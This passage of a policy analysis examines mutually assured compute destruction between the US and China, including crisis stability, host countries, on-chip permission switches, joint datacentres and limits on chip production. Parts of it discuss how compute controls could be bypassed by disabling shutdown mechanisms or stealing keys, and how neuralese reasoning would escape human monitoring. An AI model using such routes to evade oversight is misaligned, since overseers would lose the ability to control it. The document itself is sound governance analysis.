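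Punishing in stages would apply the same idea over time. China could begin with the tariffs and export controls that Kokotajlo expects governments to use in lesser disputes, then destroy the offending site, then several more, and threaten the rest only at the end. NATO made a similar change in 1967 when it adopted flexible response, partly because few people believed it would answer every Soviet attack with all-out nuclear war.

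Smaller punishments work best against a small breach that inspectors find early. If the violator can move its work to other sites, destroying part of its compute achieves little. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion that would have taken 15 days would take about 24 days if the violator lost half its compute, and 75 days if it lost 90%. By the same estimate, China would have to destroy nearly 99% of the violator's compute to make the explosion take a year.

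Each stage also takes time. If China gave the United States three days to respond to each of four steps, 12 days would pass before it reached full destruction. China could accept that delay if an intelligence explosion took a year, but not as easily if it took 15 days. The country in breach might also ignore the limit and respond to the loss of one site by destroying ten.

Staged punishment is probably more credible than all-or-nothing destruction in the early years of a deal, and it would give a nervous leader a milder option. It can't replace the threat of total destruction, because a party that expected China to stop at one building could cheat and accept the loss.

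### More than two AI powers

The calculations so far assume two countries, each able to destroy all of the other's new compute. But during the 2030s, more countries would acquire enough chips and expertise to start a dangerous intelligence explosion.

In Davidson's European example, the United States and China can each reach only some of the datacentres. Suppose each can reach half. If the United States attacked and China did nothing, Europe's intelligence explosion would take only about 1.6 times as long. If China were Europe's partner, the United States could do little more to slow it.

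Even if neither power is helping Europe, each would rather the other attacked. Both would suffer from a European explosion, but whoever attacks risks retaliation. If each has a 70% chance of acting and they decide independently, both will act only 49% of the time.

More powers would make punishment more likely if each could carry out the full threat alone. Zvi quotes Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as saying that MACD would give any one of two to five parties the ability to start a "global compute winter". Suppose there are five, and each independently has a 30% chance of acting after a breach. The chance that at least one acts is 83%, just above the 80% needed in the earlier example.

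Buterin likes this better than arrangements in which a few governments can cut off people they consider bad while exempting themselves. He is right that it would spread the power to punish more widely. But every additional party could also start the winter for its own reasons, and it would be hard to find a host country within easy military reach of five powers. Continue messages would be more practical, since a chip could require one from each power. Kokotajlo wants the major powers, but not North Korea, to have this ability. A country with plenty of AI compute but no say in destroying anyone else's would have little reason to sign.

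### Letting an automatic system decide

Davidson suggests letting AI systems bomb the datacentres without human approval, mainly because leaders might not dare to act. A potential cheat could then no longer hope that the other side's president would hold back to protect the economy, or would still be deliberating when the intelligence explosion finished. If the system always worked, punishment would be almost certain. Cheating would then be pointless unless the cheat could copy enough out of the datacentres first, so the system might never have to destroy anything.

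Nuclear strategists considered automatic retaliation during the Cold War. Herman Kahn described a "doomsday machine" that would destroy the world automatically after an attack, but he considered it unacceptable because a mistake would be terrible. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system to ensure it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead, but left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

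An automatic system would turn a false alarm into a real disaster. In the earlier example with two independent checks, where the second was wrong 1 time in 100, an average of 0.37 false alarms got through in ten years, which gives about a 31% chance of at least one. If the resulting disaster does 26 units of harm, the expected harm from mistakes is about 8 units. Suppose the system also lowers the chance of a real breach in those ten years from 20% to 5%, and each breach would do 40 units of harm. That prevents only 6 units of expected harm, so the system does more harm than good. If the second check were wrong only 1 time in 10,000, the expected harm from mistakes would fall to about 0.1 units, and the system would be well worth having. Whether to build it therefore depends mostly on an error rate that nobody has measured.

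Even if the system were accurate, somebody would have to define a violation precisely enough for software to recognise it, and the governments might disagree about whether a new training method was allowed. A third country could try to fake a violation so that the system destroyed the datacentres of both its rivals. The parties would also be giving an AI the power to bomb most of the world economy, even though they had made the agreement because they didn't yet trust AI.

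Plan A eventually gives AI systems this sort of authority. Astral Codex Ten describes a handover around 2040, once researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned (that they reliably want what people intend). The AIs would then control the nuclear missiles, among other things, while humans continued to make everyday policy. In one example, the AI refuses to launch when someone attempts a coup. Refusing to destroy things is much safer than deciding to destroy them, because a mistaken refusal usually leaves time to try again.

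On the faster estimates, governments would want an automatic system by about 2033, when an intelligence explosion could take only 15 days, but Plan A doesn't expect AIs that people can fully trust until around 2040. By then, the research that made those AIs trustworthy should also have made an intelligence explosion much less likely to end in loss of control, though one country could still use it to dominate the others.

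A less extreme system could announce that it would destroy the datacentres in 48 hours unless the country's leader cancelled the order. Delay would then lead to punishment instead of protecting the cheat, and people would have two days to spot a false alarm. This would help if the leader couldn't decide, but a leader who cared more about the economy than about carrying out the threat would cancel the order, and the cheat would know that in advance.

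## Pre-emption, coercion and war as risks of agreed vulnerability

A government could also destroy its rival's datacentres when nobody had broken the agreement. It might believe a false alarm, or want to win a dispute unrelated to AI. Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) would make either kind of attack easier, because each country would have put its new compute within the other's reach.

### Vulnerable weapons and vulnerable valuables

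Two governments can go to war although both would prefer peace when crisis stability is low, meaning that there is an advantage to striking first. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that if this advantage is large and war seems likely anyway, even a peaceful government may attack, because it expects to be attacked if it waits. Its rival sees it preparing and gets ready too.

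Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compared an unstable balance to a gunfight in the Old West. Either man could kill the other, so each had a reason to shoot first. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by drawing early. Schelling concluded that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons rather than people. If a bomber is parked in the open, the enemy has a reason to destroy it, and the owner has a reason to use it before that happens. Destroying a city, by contrast, would not reduce the other side's ability to retaliate.

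Destroying an enemy city also gives up the leverage gained by threatening it. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, proposed sparing Soviet cities at the start of a nuclear war. A passage by Schelling in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026) explains that intact cities gave the United States influence over the enemy.

Suppose a government loses *F* if it strikes first, *S* if its rival does, and nothing if neither strikes. If it thinks its rival will attack with probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is *pS*. Striking first gives a smaller expected loss only if *p* is greater than *F* ÷ *S*.

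| What is exposed | Loss if it strikes first (*F*) | Loss if its rival does (*S*) | Strikes if it thinks an attack is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Datacentres | 26 | 26 | Never |
| Datacentres that the armed forces rely on | 26 | 40 | 65% |

The numbers are invented. The 26 is what China would lose, in the previous section's example, if the two countries destroyed each other's new compute. With ordinary datacentres the loss is the same whoever goes first, so striking first isn't worthwhile, however much a country fears an attack.

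### Would owners have to use their datacentres or lose them?

Friedman argues that exposed datacentres would create the pressure to strike first that Schelling wanted to remove. Nuclear forces can survive a first strike, but a rival could threaten to destroy these economic assets, and their owners would have to use them before losing them.

By Schelling's reasoning, the datacentres should be safer because they are hostages. China could retaliate with its army on the Mongolian border or by withholding continue messages, and it doesn't need its datacentres in Canada to do either. If the United States destroyed those datacentres, China could destroy the American ones in Mongolia an hour later. The equipment that issues continue messages would also be a poor target, because attacking it would stop America's own chips.

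Friedman's argument is much stronger if the armed forces depend on the exposed compute, because whoever struck first would then weaken the other side's military as well as its economy (the third row of the table). The protected reserve would be tiny by 2040, so armed forces that wanted good AI would be tempted to use the exposed compute, even though it would be unwise to run a war from servers beside the Chinese border.

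An owner that expects to lose its datacentre could also use it first to start a forbidden intelligence explosion. If an explosion takes a year, an owner that expects to lose its chips next week gains almost nothing by starting one, but on the most extreme estimate an explosion would take only 14 hours by 2040. Forethought adds that a government has a reason to start its own explosion first if it fears that someone else will start one in secret. Friedman's worry is therefore weak in the early years of a deal and gets stronger as the compute overhang grows.

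A cheat might also strike first. According to Forethought, it would be ready to destroy the other side's datacentres as soon as anyone detected its secret project. Striking first would benefit the cheat only if it could keep its own chips running afterwards, by defending its datacentres or by having disabled the shutdown mechanism beforehand.

### A strike on a mistaken alarm

In one hypothetical case, an ice storm in Alberta cuts off a Chinese datacentre in 2034, and its monitors stop reporting for two days. An informant has just told American intelligence that a Chinese company is planning a forbidden training run, so the president sends troops to destroy the chips. Inspectors later find that nothing forbidden was happening at the site.

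China would have known that from the start. To Beijing, the attack would look like deliberate aggression with the storm as an excuse, and Chinese leaders would have to decide quickly whether the other datacentres were next. China may be more likely to retaliate if it is innocent than if it is guilty, because a guilty state would know why it was attacked.

The best reply is that the United States could have waited. Schelling pointed out that a country whose forces can survive an attack has less need to react quickly to a doubtful warning. The United States could have sent inspectors to Alberta and still been able to punish China later. The urgency depends only on how fast a breach could happen, so two days of silence should cause little alarm in 2031 but a great deal in 2040.

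An agreement could also require compensation for mistaken attacks. A site the size of Colossus 2 costs tens of billions of dollars, which the United States could afford. An immediate offer to pay would help China tell an error from the start of a campaign, but not if the United States had already destroyed all 50 of China's datacentres.

### A threat over Taiwan

Suppose China and the United States have both fully complied with the AI agreement when, in 2036, China blockades Taiwan and the United States prepares to send warships through the blockade. China then announces that if the warships come, its troops will occupy every American datacentre in Mongolia.

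Kokotajlo expects the losses from destroying compute to deter such threats. He is probably right about small disputes, such as those over tariffs, but deterrence may fail in the disputes most likely to cause a war. A Chinese leader who valued Taiwan at 30 units, for example, could be serious about the threat, since carrying it out would mean losing only 26.

Staged punishment weakens even the protection against blackmail over small disputes, because the smaller steps that make punishment believable after a breach also reduce what a blackmailer stands to lose. If each side has 50 datacentres and destroys one of the other's, China loses about half a unit, so it could credibly threaten a single site over a tariff worth one unit.

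China's threat might work even if China were unwilling to carry it out. Jervis discusses Schelling's idea of threats that leave something to chance, in which a government starts a confrontation that nobody fully controls. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a local Soviet officer had an American U-2 spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes. Large Chinese exercises on the Mongolian border could frighten Washington in the same way, because a nervous officer might act too soon.

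Schelling worked on coercion and stability at the same time. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes a memo on nuclear strategy that he sent President Kennedy at the height of the Berlin crisis, and treats nuclear coercion as close to the opposite of strategic stability. In Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schellings Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (2026), Gavin describes strategic stability as a condition in which both sides accept being vulnerable and neither has a reason to strike first. Under MACD, the same exposed datacentres would serve both coercion and stability.

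The United States could threaten China's datacentres in Canada, and the two threats might cancel out. China might even decide not to blockade Taiwan for fear of losing those datacentres. This is the best argument that MACD would make a war less likely, and nobody can rule it out.

But unrelated disputes do disrupt arms agreements. Astral Codex Ten notes that in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, over Ukraine. Russia stopped taking part in inspections but said it would keep to the limits on warheads. If a government barred inspectors under MACD to protest about Taiwan, the agreement might define that visible act as a breach. The other side would then have grounds to destroy that government's datacentres, even if no one had trained anything forbidden.

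### A strike by the side that needs AI less

Mutual destruction might not hurt the two countries equally. One critic of Plan A imagines China deciding that it could manage without AI chips better than the United States could, and setting off the destruction to get ahead.

Suppose the American economy is worth 100 units and the Chinese economy 80, and 60% of the American economy depends on exposed compute but only 30% of the Chinese. If both countries lose that compute, the United States has 40 units left and China has 56. China would then have the larger economy without having built any dangerous AI. An American president who foresaw this would refuse to sign the agreement.

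China's position in AI would get worse, however. On Plan A's figures, its compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth, so it would probably lose any race that followed. That gives Chinese leaders a good reason not to strike only if they think AI, rather than factories, will decide who dominates. The plan would therefore make the new factories and robots vulnerable too, so that China couldn't sacrifice its chips and keep its new industry.

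Unequal growth could create the same temptation. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would be nine times bigger than China's after ten years. If nearly all that growth were in places the other side could destroy, China could wipe out the American lead in an afternoon. In Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours, countries limit their economies to doubling once a year, which should prevent such gaps.

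Governments could also base each side's exposure on what it stood to lose instead of how many chips it had. In the example, China would put more of its industry at risk, or the United States less, until both faced a similar loss. These losses would be difficult to measure because each government, wanting to expose as little as possible, would exaggerate how much it already depended on AI.

### Troops at a datacentre

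Suppose China accuses the United States of hiding a training run in Mongolia, and Washington denies it and flies 500 soldiers to the site. They couldn't hold it for long, but China could no longer take it without killing Americans. The small Western garrisons in Berlin served the same purpose during the Cold War. They could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but an attack on them would have brought their governments into a war.

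An owner that is cheating has the strongest motive to send troops, but an innocent owner might also send them if it feared a seizure. China therefore couldn't tell from the troops' presence whether the owner was cheating.

Geography would help enforce Forethought's proposed ban on the owner's forces near the host country. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so American troops would have to cross the airspace of one or the other to get there. Chinese troops would have to cross the Pacific to reach Canada. The ban would need to cover even a small armed guard, since killing 20 American soldiers could start a war almost as easily as killing 500. The host's police could guard the sites against thieves instead.

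In peacetime, every American chip and spare part bound for Mongolia would have to travel through or over China or Russia. If Russia cooperated, China could delay the whole programme for months without using force. The United States would have similar but weaker leverage over Canada, because Canada has its own coasts.

Seizing a datacentre could be more tempting than destroying it. Kokotajlo assumes that American staff would wreck the chips before Chinese troops arrived. If the staff failed, the captured chips would keep working, because their continue messages would come from China. On the figures for 2040, China would capture 350,000 units of compute. Even if the United States destroyed all 200,000 of China's original units, China would have far more than it started with, and the United States would have 80 units.

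That would greatly reward moving first and destroy crisis stability. A hostage should be worth little to whoever holds it, so the obvious correction is to make every chip need regular permission from both its owner and the rival. The chip would then stop working once either side withdrew permission. Without a safeguard like this, the physical half of the proposal would depend on a few hundred employees staying behind to destroy equipment while an army approached.

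### What the host countries would risk

Zvi quotes the entrepreneur Kyle Corbitt, who doesn't expect Canadian voters to let China build thousands of datacentres, especially if Canada is chosen because the United States could easily attack them there. Zvi doesn't think this is one of the harder parts of the plan, as long as the economics work. He points out that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible beforehand.

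Corbitt's argument is more convincing, at least for Canada. Most of the money would go to governments and landowners, while people nearby would live beside a target. American voters rejected datacentres in nearly all of the local ballots of November 2026, when the objections were about electricity bills and water. Canadians would have a further reason to object. President Trump spoke repeatedly in 2025 of making Canada the 51st American state, and few Canadians would want to give American troops a standing right to cross the border and wreck datacentres.

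Canada can also attract datacentres without taking this risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled ten possible host countries and placed Canada among the four with the best returns. Mongolia has fewer alternatives and might accept a worse bargain. Its constitution forbids foreign troops on its territory unless a law permits them, so its parliament would have to vote openly for a Chinese right of entry.

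Under Plan A, datacentres are partly a reward. Astral Codex Ten lists them among the benefits other countries would get for following the rules. An ordinary datacentre may well be a benefit, but the host of a hostage datacentre would want payment for the danger.

Canada's consent would also affect the risk of war. If Canada had agreed in advance that the United States could destroy the Chinese sites, doing so would not be an attack on Canada. But a new Canadian government might withdraw that consent, and American troops who crossed the border anyway would be invading an ally. A treaty could require several years' notice of withdrawal, which would leave enough time to move the chips elsewhere. It would also have to specify whether Canada could refuse entry in a particular case. A right to refuse would let Canada veto American enforcement, but without that right Canada would have given up part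 of its sovereignty.

A less obvious danger for hosts is that the sudden destruction of datacentres could black out their power grids. When demand suddenly disappears, power stations have to cut their output within seconds or risk a blackout. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia made about 60 datacentres switch to their own generators at once, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand. The grid there was large enough to cope. Mongolia's whole grid has a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, so the sites would need power stations separate from the national grid to avoid this risk.

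### Would destruction be bloodless?

80,000 Hours' summary of the plan describes sites in third countries that the other side could destroy "bloodlessly". Kokotajlo is more careful in the interview itself, where he wants a relatively bloodless method that would offer a way out of a world war instead of a way into one.

Attacks on home soil look considerably worse. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, the source of the computer model discussed earlier, argues that a small, decisive strike would be easier to present as limited and to combine with an offer to negotiate. A few sites in Mongolia would suit such a strike much better than dozens across the United States.

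Missiles are also easy to misread. If missiles were approaching Northern Virginia, an American president would have minutes to decide whether they were aimed at a datacentre or the Pentagon. The president would not mistake Chinese troops driving into a datacentre in Mongolia for an attempt to destroy the American government.

A given strike is therefore much less likely to start a war if it happens in a third country, but governments may also strike more often if striking is easier. Suppose a strike leads to war 40% of the time on home soil and 5% of the time in Mongolia. If governments are ten times as likely to attempt a strike in Mongolia, the total risk of war rises, because each strike is only eight times less likely to cause one. The heavy economic cost of MACD should keep strikes rare, so a tenfold increase may be too pessimistic, but any plan to make destruction both easy and safe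 still has to account for how often it would happen.

The attacks of 2026 took place in wars that had already begun, so they offer little guidance on a peacetime strike. No one knows what would follow one, but each government would have just lost most of its economic growth and would blame the other. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* argues that time gained by attacking is less useful, for both national security and AI safety, than time gained in other ways. Chinese and American researchers who had been publishing safety work together would presumably stop after a strike.

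### Hospitals, payments and power without AI

Most of the deaths from an attack on the datacentres might happen far away from them. This is because AI does nearly all the work by the mid-2030s in Plan A, and destroying the new compute would stop much of that work within hours.

If this happened today, the damage to essential services would be fairly small. Hospitals keep patient records and banks keep accounts on ordinary computers, which MACD would not touch, and doctors can read X-rays without AI. The danger grows as organisations hand work over to AI and stop training people to do it. In 2036, a hospital might rely on AI to check prescriptions and direct its ambulances, a bank to approve every payment, and a power company to decide minute by minute which stations to run.

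Even a brief failure of ordinary software can do a lot of harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of the world's total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Staff repaired most of the machines within days and worked by hand in the meantime. After mutual destruction, however, the chips would be permanently lost, and with only 8% of Americans in paid work, hardly anyone would have recent practice doing the work by hand.

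Nobody seems to have estimated how many people this would kill. About 3 million Americans die in a normal year. If the disruption raised that by 2% for one year, 60,000 more would die, and it would be badly misleading to call the attack bloodless even if every employee walked out of the datacentres unharmed.

The protected cold-storage chips would not prevent this. By 2040 they would provide only about 1/4,400 of American compute, and they may be too old to run the newest models. The parties could set aside more chips for essential services, but any surviving chips can also speed up the race that follows. The table uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much extra compute speeds up an intelligence explosion.

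| Share of American compute kept for essential services in 2040 | Units left after destruction | Length of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 430 | About 4 months |
| 1% | 3,580 | About 26 days |

Keeping just 1% of chips protected would undo most of the purpose of MACD. Slow connections between the protected chips would make them much worse at large training runs, but they could still run copies of an AI that does research. Spreading the chips among hospitals and power companies would help more, since a government would need time to collect them and people would notice it doing so.

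Cheaper precautions would help regardless of what the parties decided about chips. Essential services could keep simple software that runs on ordinary computers, and governments could require hospitals and grid operators to work without AI for a day every few months. The first exercises would probably go badly, which is a good reason to hold them before signing any agreement.

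## Switching chips off, sharing a site or limiting growth instead of destroying datacentres

Much of the harm in mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) comes from the loss being permanent, so it would help if a rival could switch the chips off and restart them later. A hospital would probably cope with losing its AI for a weekend, but might take years to recover if the loss were permanent. Governments could also share a datacentre, make fewer chips, or halt frontier AI development altogether.

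### How a chip could need permission

Under Plan A, American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them messages to continue, and Chinese chips would depend on American messages in the same way. A stop signal would be much less reliable, because the chip's owner could block it.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. For an American chip it would work roughly like this:

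1. The manufacturer builds China's public key into a small security circuit on the chip. With this key the circuit can recognise China's signature, but nobody can use it to forge one. China keeps the private key that produces the signatures.
2. The circuit generates a long random number, which the datacentre sends to China.
3. If China has no objection, it signs a message containing that number and stating how much longer the chip may run.
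4. The circuit checks the signature and the number. Nobody can reuse an old message, because the number in it is out of date.
5. The circuit adds the new allowance to a counter, which runs down as the chip works. At zero, the circuit blocks something the chip can't do without, such as routing data.

In Petrie's design, the permission covers a set number of operations. It could carry an expiry date instead, but the circuit would then need a clock that the owner couldn't alter. A day's allowance for an H100 at full speed would be about 170 million trillion 8-bit operations. The counter would need a maximum so that an owner couldn't save up permissions by leaving chips idle.

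Petrie proposes putting thousands of these circuits in each chip, so that anyone trying to bypass them would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

### How long a permission should last

Permissions that expire quickly stop a cheat sooner, but they also make it more likely that a broken cable will shut down a datacentre that is following the rules. Suppose a site renews its permissions constantly and shuts down only if it loses contact with the rival country for longer than they last. It loses contact for more than an hour five times a year, and longer failures are proportionately rarer, so it loses contact for more than ten hours once every two years. As in the earlier time budget, monitors need a day to detect a breach and leaders need a week to decide.

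| Permission lasts | Accidental shutdowns per year at 50 sites | Longest time to stop a breach | In time for a 15-day intelligence explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 250 | 8 days | Yes |
| 1 day | 10 | 9 days | Yes |
| 1 week | 1.5 | 15 days | No |
| 30 days | 0.35 | 38 days | No |

The failure rates are invented, but one day looks like a sensible length for 2033. Cutting it to an hour would cause 25 times as many accidental shutdowns and save less than a day, which is little compared with the week leaders would still take to decide.

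Ten shutdowns a year might be tolerable, because the chips would restart as soon as new permissions arrived and a training run could resume from a saved copy. Petrie also suggests sending permissions by satellite or carrying them on storage devices in an emergency. The flight from Beijing to Mongolia's capital takes about two hours, so a courier could often arrive before a one-day permission ran out.

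The two countries could start with week-long permissions and shorten them as the compute overhang grew. They should agree the schedule in advance, because a country that suddenly shortened its permissions during a crisis would seem to be preparing to cut the other off.

### A threat that costs less to carry out

Switching off chips by withholding messages would be a more believable punishment than destroying datacentres. In the earlier example, a government that mainly feared losing the AI race would not give up 26 units to gain 2. Suppose instead that the two countries switch off each other's new chips for a month, each losing half a unit, and that negotiations meanwhile have an even chance of ending the breach. The government would then gain 1 unit on average for the half unit it lost, so even this government would act.

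But a cheap punishment is also a cheap way to bully someone, as with the threat to destroy a single datacentre over a tariff.

Switching chips off also leaves the overhang in place, because the owner still has the chips. If talks fail, the owner can spend months trying to get them working again. Requiring continue messages could allow time for inspections and negotiations, but a government that wanted to deny the owner the chips permanently would still have to destroy or remove them.

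### What chips could still do without permission

Chips could be slowed instead of stopped completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. That would be useful against smugglers, but the limit is far too high for MACD, because in 2040 even 1% of American compute would be enough for an intelligence explosion in under a month.

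It would be better to restrict what the chips can do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor, which can enforce rules such as a limit on training. When a permission ran out, the processor could still let the chip run models that the governments had approved beforehand.

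A hospital could then keep using the AI that checks its prescriptions, even though nobody could train a new model. This might solve much of the problem of keeping essential services running, provided the approved models couldn't do AI research. But the owner could refuse updates to these fallback rules, so governments might be unable to fix a loophole they found later.

### Tampering, trust and keys

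American engineers would have years to study the chips in their own datacentres, with their government's help, and making a chip that could withstand this would be very hard. Ansari argues for a lower standard, which is that inspectors must be able to tell if someone has tampered with a chip. That would suit MACD, because Chinese inspectors would be visiting the American sites anyway.

China would also have to trust the manufacturer. Most of the chips would come from Nvidia, an American company, and Chinese officials would suspect a hidden way round the switch. American officials would have the same worry about Huawei. Petrie suggests letting outsiders audit the design and take apart a random sample of finished chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a datacentre's traffic with equipment that wouldn't require both countries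 to trust the same processor. The method is only a concept so far, and it would monitor the chips but couldn't stop them.

The keys would be an obvious target for spies. If the United States stole China's private key, it could issue its own permissions. If China lost every copy of its key, the American chips would stop for good. Backups would protect against loss. Requiring several key holders to sign together would make theft harder, and using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage.

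Nvidia said that no secret backdoor is a good one, because every backdoor is a dangerous vulnerability (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). An agreed off switch with a published design wouldn't be secret, but it would still be a dangerous vulnerability, because one flaw in it could stop a large part of the world's AI at once.

### How close the technology is

Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough chips. If work began at the start of 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035, but the overhang might already be dangerous by 2033.

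The most ambitious version, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, has received very little money. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that work on it received about $4 million in November 2024, enough to buy about 120 H100s at their release price. Engineers demonstrated an early prototype that month. By early 2026 no project was active, though a few start-ups were working on tamper protection. The article estimates that with plenty of money and the chipmakers' help, fully tamper-proof chips could be widespread between 2032 and 2037. Protection added to existing chips, combined with inspections, might be ready between 2029 and 2033.

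In 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic US congressman and former physicist, was preparing a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is now considering, only covers locating chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to check its operating licence.

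Such a law would help develop the technology, but it would let Washington switch off chips in other countries. MACD would require Congress to let Beijing switch off American chips, which is much harder to vote for.

### One datacentre that both countries run

The United States and China could train frontier models together at a single site, as European countries do particle physics together at CERN. Each country's staff would see what the other's were doing, so anyone attempting a forbidden training run would have to hide it from colleagues in the same building. Both countries would get each new model at the same time. The United States would have to share its best methods with China, as it would under Plan A.

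A joint site couldn't hold all the world's chips, because the 200 million H100-equivalents that Plan A expects by 2029 would draw about 170 gigawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency. Two million of them, enough for a very large training project, would need only 1.7 gigawatts. But inspectors would still have to check that nobody was using the other 198 million to train a rival model.

The harder problem with a joint site is where to put it, because the host country could seize it. American police could quickly take over a site in Nevada, and Chinese police could do the same in Inner Mongolia. A site in Switzerland would be safer from both governments, though the Swiss would have to resist pressure from them. A joint site is safest with no army nearby, whereas MACD needs each country's army to be near the other's datacentres.

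American officials faced the same problem with nuclear energy in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own all dangerous nuclear plants worldwide. It recommended spreading the plants among countries so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States presented to the United Nations.

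For AI, this would mean jointly run sites of equal size in both countries. If either government seized the site on its territory, the other could do the same, and neither would gain an advantage in compute. But equal sites would be unfavourable to the United States, which in Plan A had ten times as much compute as China before the deal.

Wherever the site was, seizing it would be much less useful if its chips needed signatures from both countries to run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar lock on large training runs and compares it to distributing a veto. Ansari calls this speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when one of the signatories doesn't reply. Either country could also use its veto to shut the chips down completely during any quarrel.

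Joint custody might work without new chips if each country controlled something the site needed. On the International Space Station, Russia has provided most of the propulsion and the United States most of the electricity, and the two kept operating it together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. At a datacentre, Chinese staff could control the power and American staff the cooling. Either could stop the site within minutes and restart it later. An owner could escape this control only by building another gigawatt power supply, which would be hard to hide.

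### Making fewer chips

If governments limited chip production, a dangerous overhang wouldn't build up. The table uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much an intelligence explosion speeds up with extra compute. The baseline is again an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Growth of world compute per year | Compute in 2040 relative to 2030 | Length of an explosion in 2040 |
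|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 year |
| 10% | 2.6 | 6 months |
| 30% | 14 | 2 months |
| As in Plan A | 10,000 | 14 hours |

Even a limit of 30% growth a year would leave time for debate, inspections and a summit. The limit would have to apply to total compute, because a factory that made the same number of chips every year would still add more compute each year as the chips improved.

A smaller overhang would also make cheating less attractive. Petrie and colleagues report a simple model in which an agreement holds if a government that cheats has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, the race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning isn't much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the deal. At those limits, if losing is worth nothing, the expected value of cheating is 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times the value of the deal, so the government would gain almost nothing.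 If a large overhang let it finish before anyone could react and raised its chance of winning to 95%, the expected value of cheating would be about 1.28 times the value of the deal.

Inspectors could enforce a limit on production with little new technology, since so few factories make advanced chips. The main obstacle is agreeing on each country's share. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so China would have little reason to accept it, and a limit that let only China grow would have trouble getting through Congress. Chipmakers would also lose a lot of business, but nobody would have to destroy most of the economy later.

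### Software first

AI could still improve under such a limit, because researchers would find better algorithms. Tom Davidson of Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on building new datacentres and chip factories while letting algorithms improve slowly, whereas Plan A holds back algorithms and lets compute grow. Under his approach, nobody would have a vast new stock of chips to race with if the deal collapsed.

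Davidson accepts that this has a serious drawback, because a company with a fixed number of chips has more reason to build AI that reasons in a form no human can read. Leading models write out much of their reasoning in words before they answer, so people can check it for signs of a dangerous plan. A model might think more efficiently in long lists of numbers, which researchers call neuralese. A company with plenty of chips can build a more capable AI without neuralese by running a huge model that still reasons in words.

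He replies that people will eventually have to learn to make neuralese safe. Until they do, whoever breaks a ban on it first gets a more efficient method. If neuralese were ten times as efficient, switching to it would be like suddenly getting ten times as many chips.

Both sides want AIs that reason in words to help with this research. Those AIs would be much more capable under Plan A, which seems a real advantage because nobody knows how to solve the problem. But this helps only if the deal lasts long enough for people to use the AIs.

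Better algorithms are also more likely than chips to reach a covert project. The hidden Chinese project in Plan A has about one four-hundredth of the world's compute in 2029. If chip production stopped, the project would keep that share, but under Plan A its share would fall roughly a hundredfold by 2033. To keep covert projects from benefiting from better algorithms, Davidson suggests tighter security, algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips, and software that runs well only on the legal projects' hardware. These measures might help a good deal, though nobody knows whether researchers can steer progress that precisely.

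Davidson's strongest argument is that governments will learn which approach is safer as they go. If they start with software and find that they can't make neuralese safe, they can build more chips. If they start with chips and find that they can't detect a breach in time, they will have to destroy very expensive datacentres and factories, which they probably won't do.

That is right about chips, but algorithms are even harder to take back, which is why Kokotajlo prefers the opposite order. Plan A has the better order if governments would destroy the chips when necessary, because compute is then easier to reverse than algorithms. Otherwise, progress in both is permanent, and it is safer not to build the chips.

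### A full halt

Governments could also ban all training of more capable models, as MIRI's draft treaty would, and let people keep using existing ones. Regulators then wouldn't have to judge whether each new training method was safe. If chip production stopped too, no compute overhang would build up.

Besides collapse and covert projects, Astral Codex Ten gives two more reasons not to halt for very long. Technology may improve until an ordinary university computer can train a dangerous AI, and a long halt would leave the world without AI's help against other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. By its account, these reasons allow a delay of decades but not centuries.

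A halt would be at considerable risk of collapse. Plan A gives its own deal a 48% chance of breaking down or being seriously impaired in each decade. If a halt were equally fragile, it would have a 27% chance of lasting 20 years and a 4% chance of lasting 50. But a collapse would do less harm than under Plan A, because the race would restart with roughly the old number of chips and after years of extra safety research. That research would probably go more slowly than under Plan A, which relies on AIs as capable as top human experts to do most of it.

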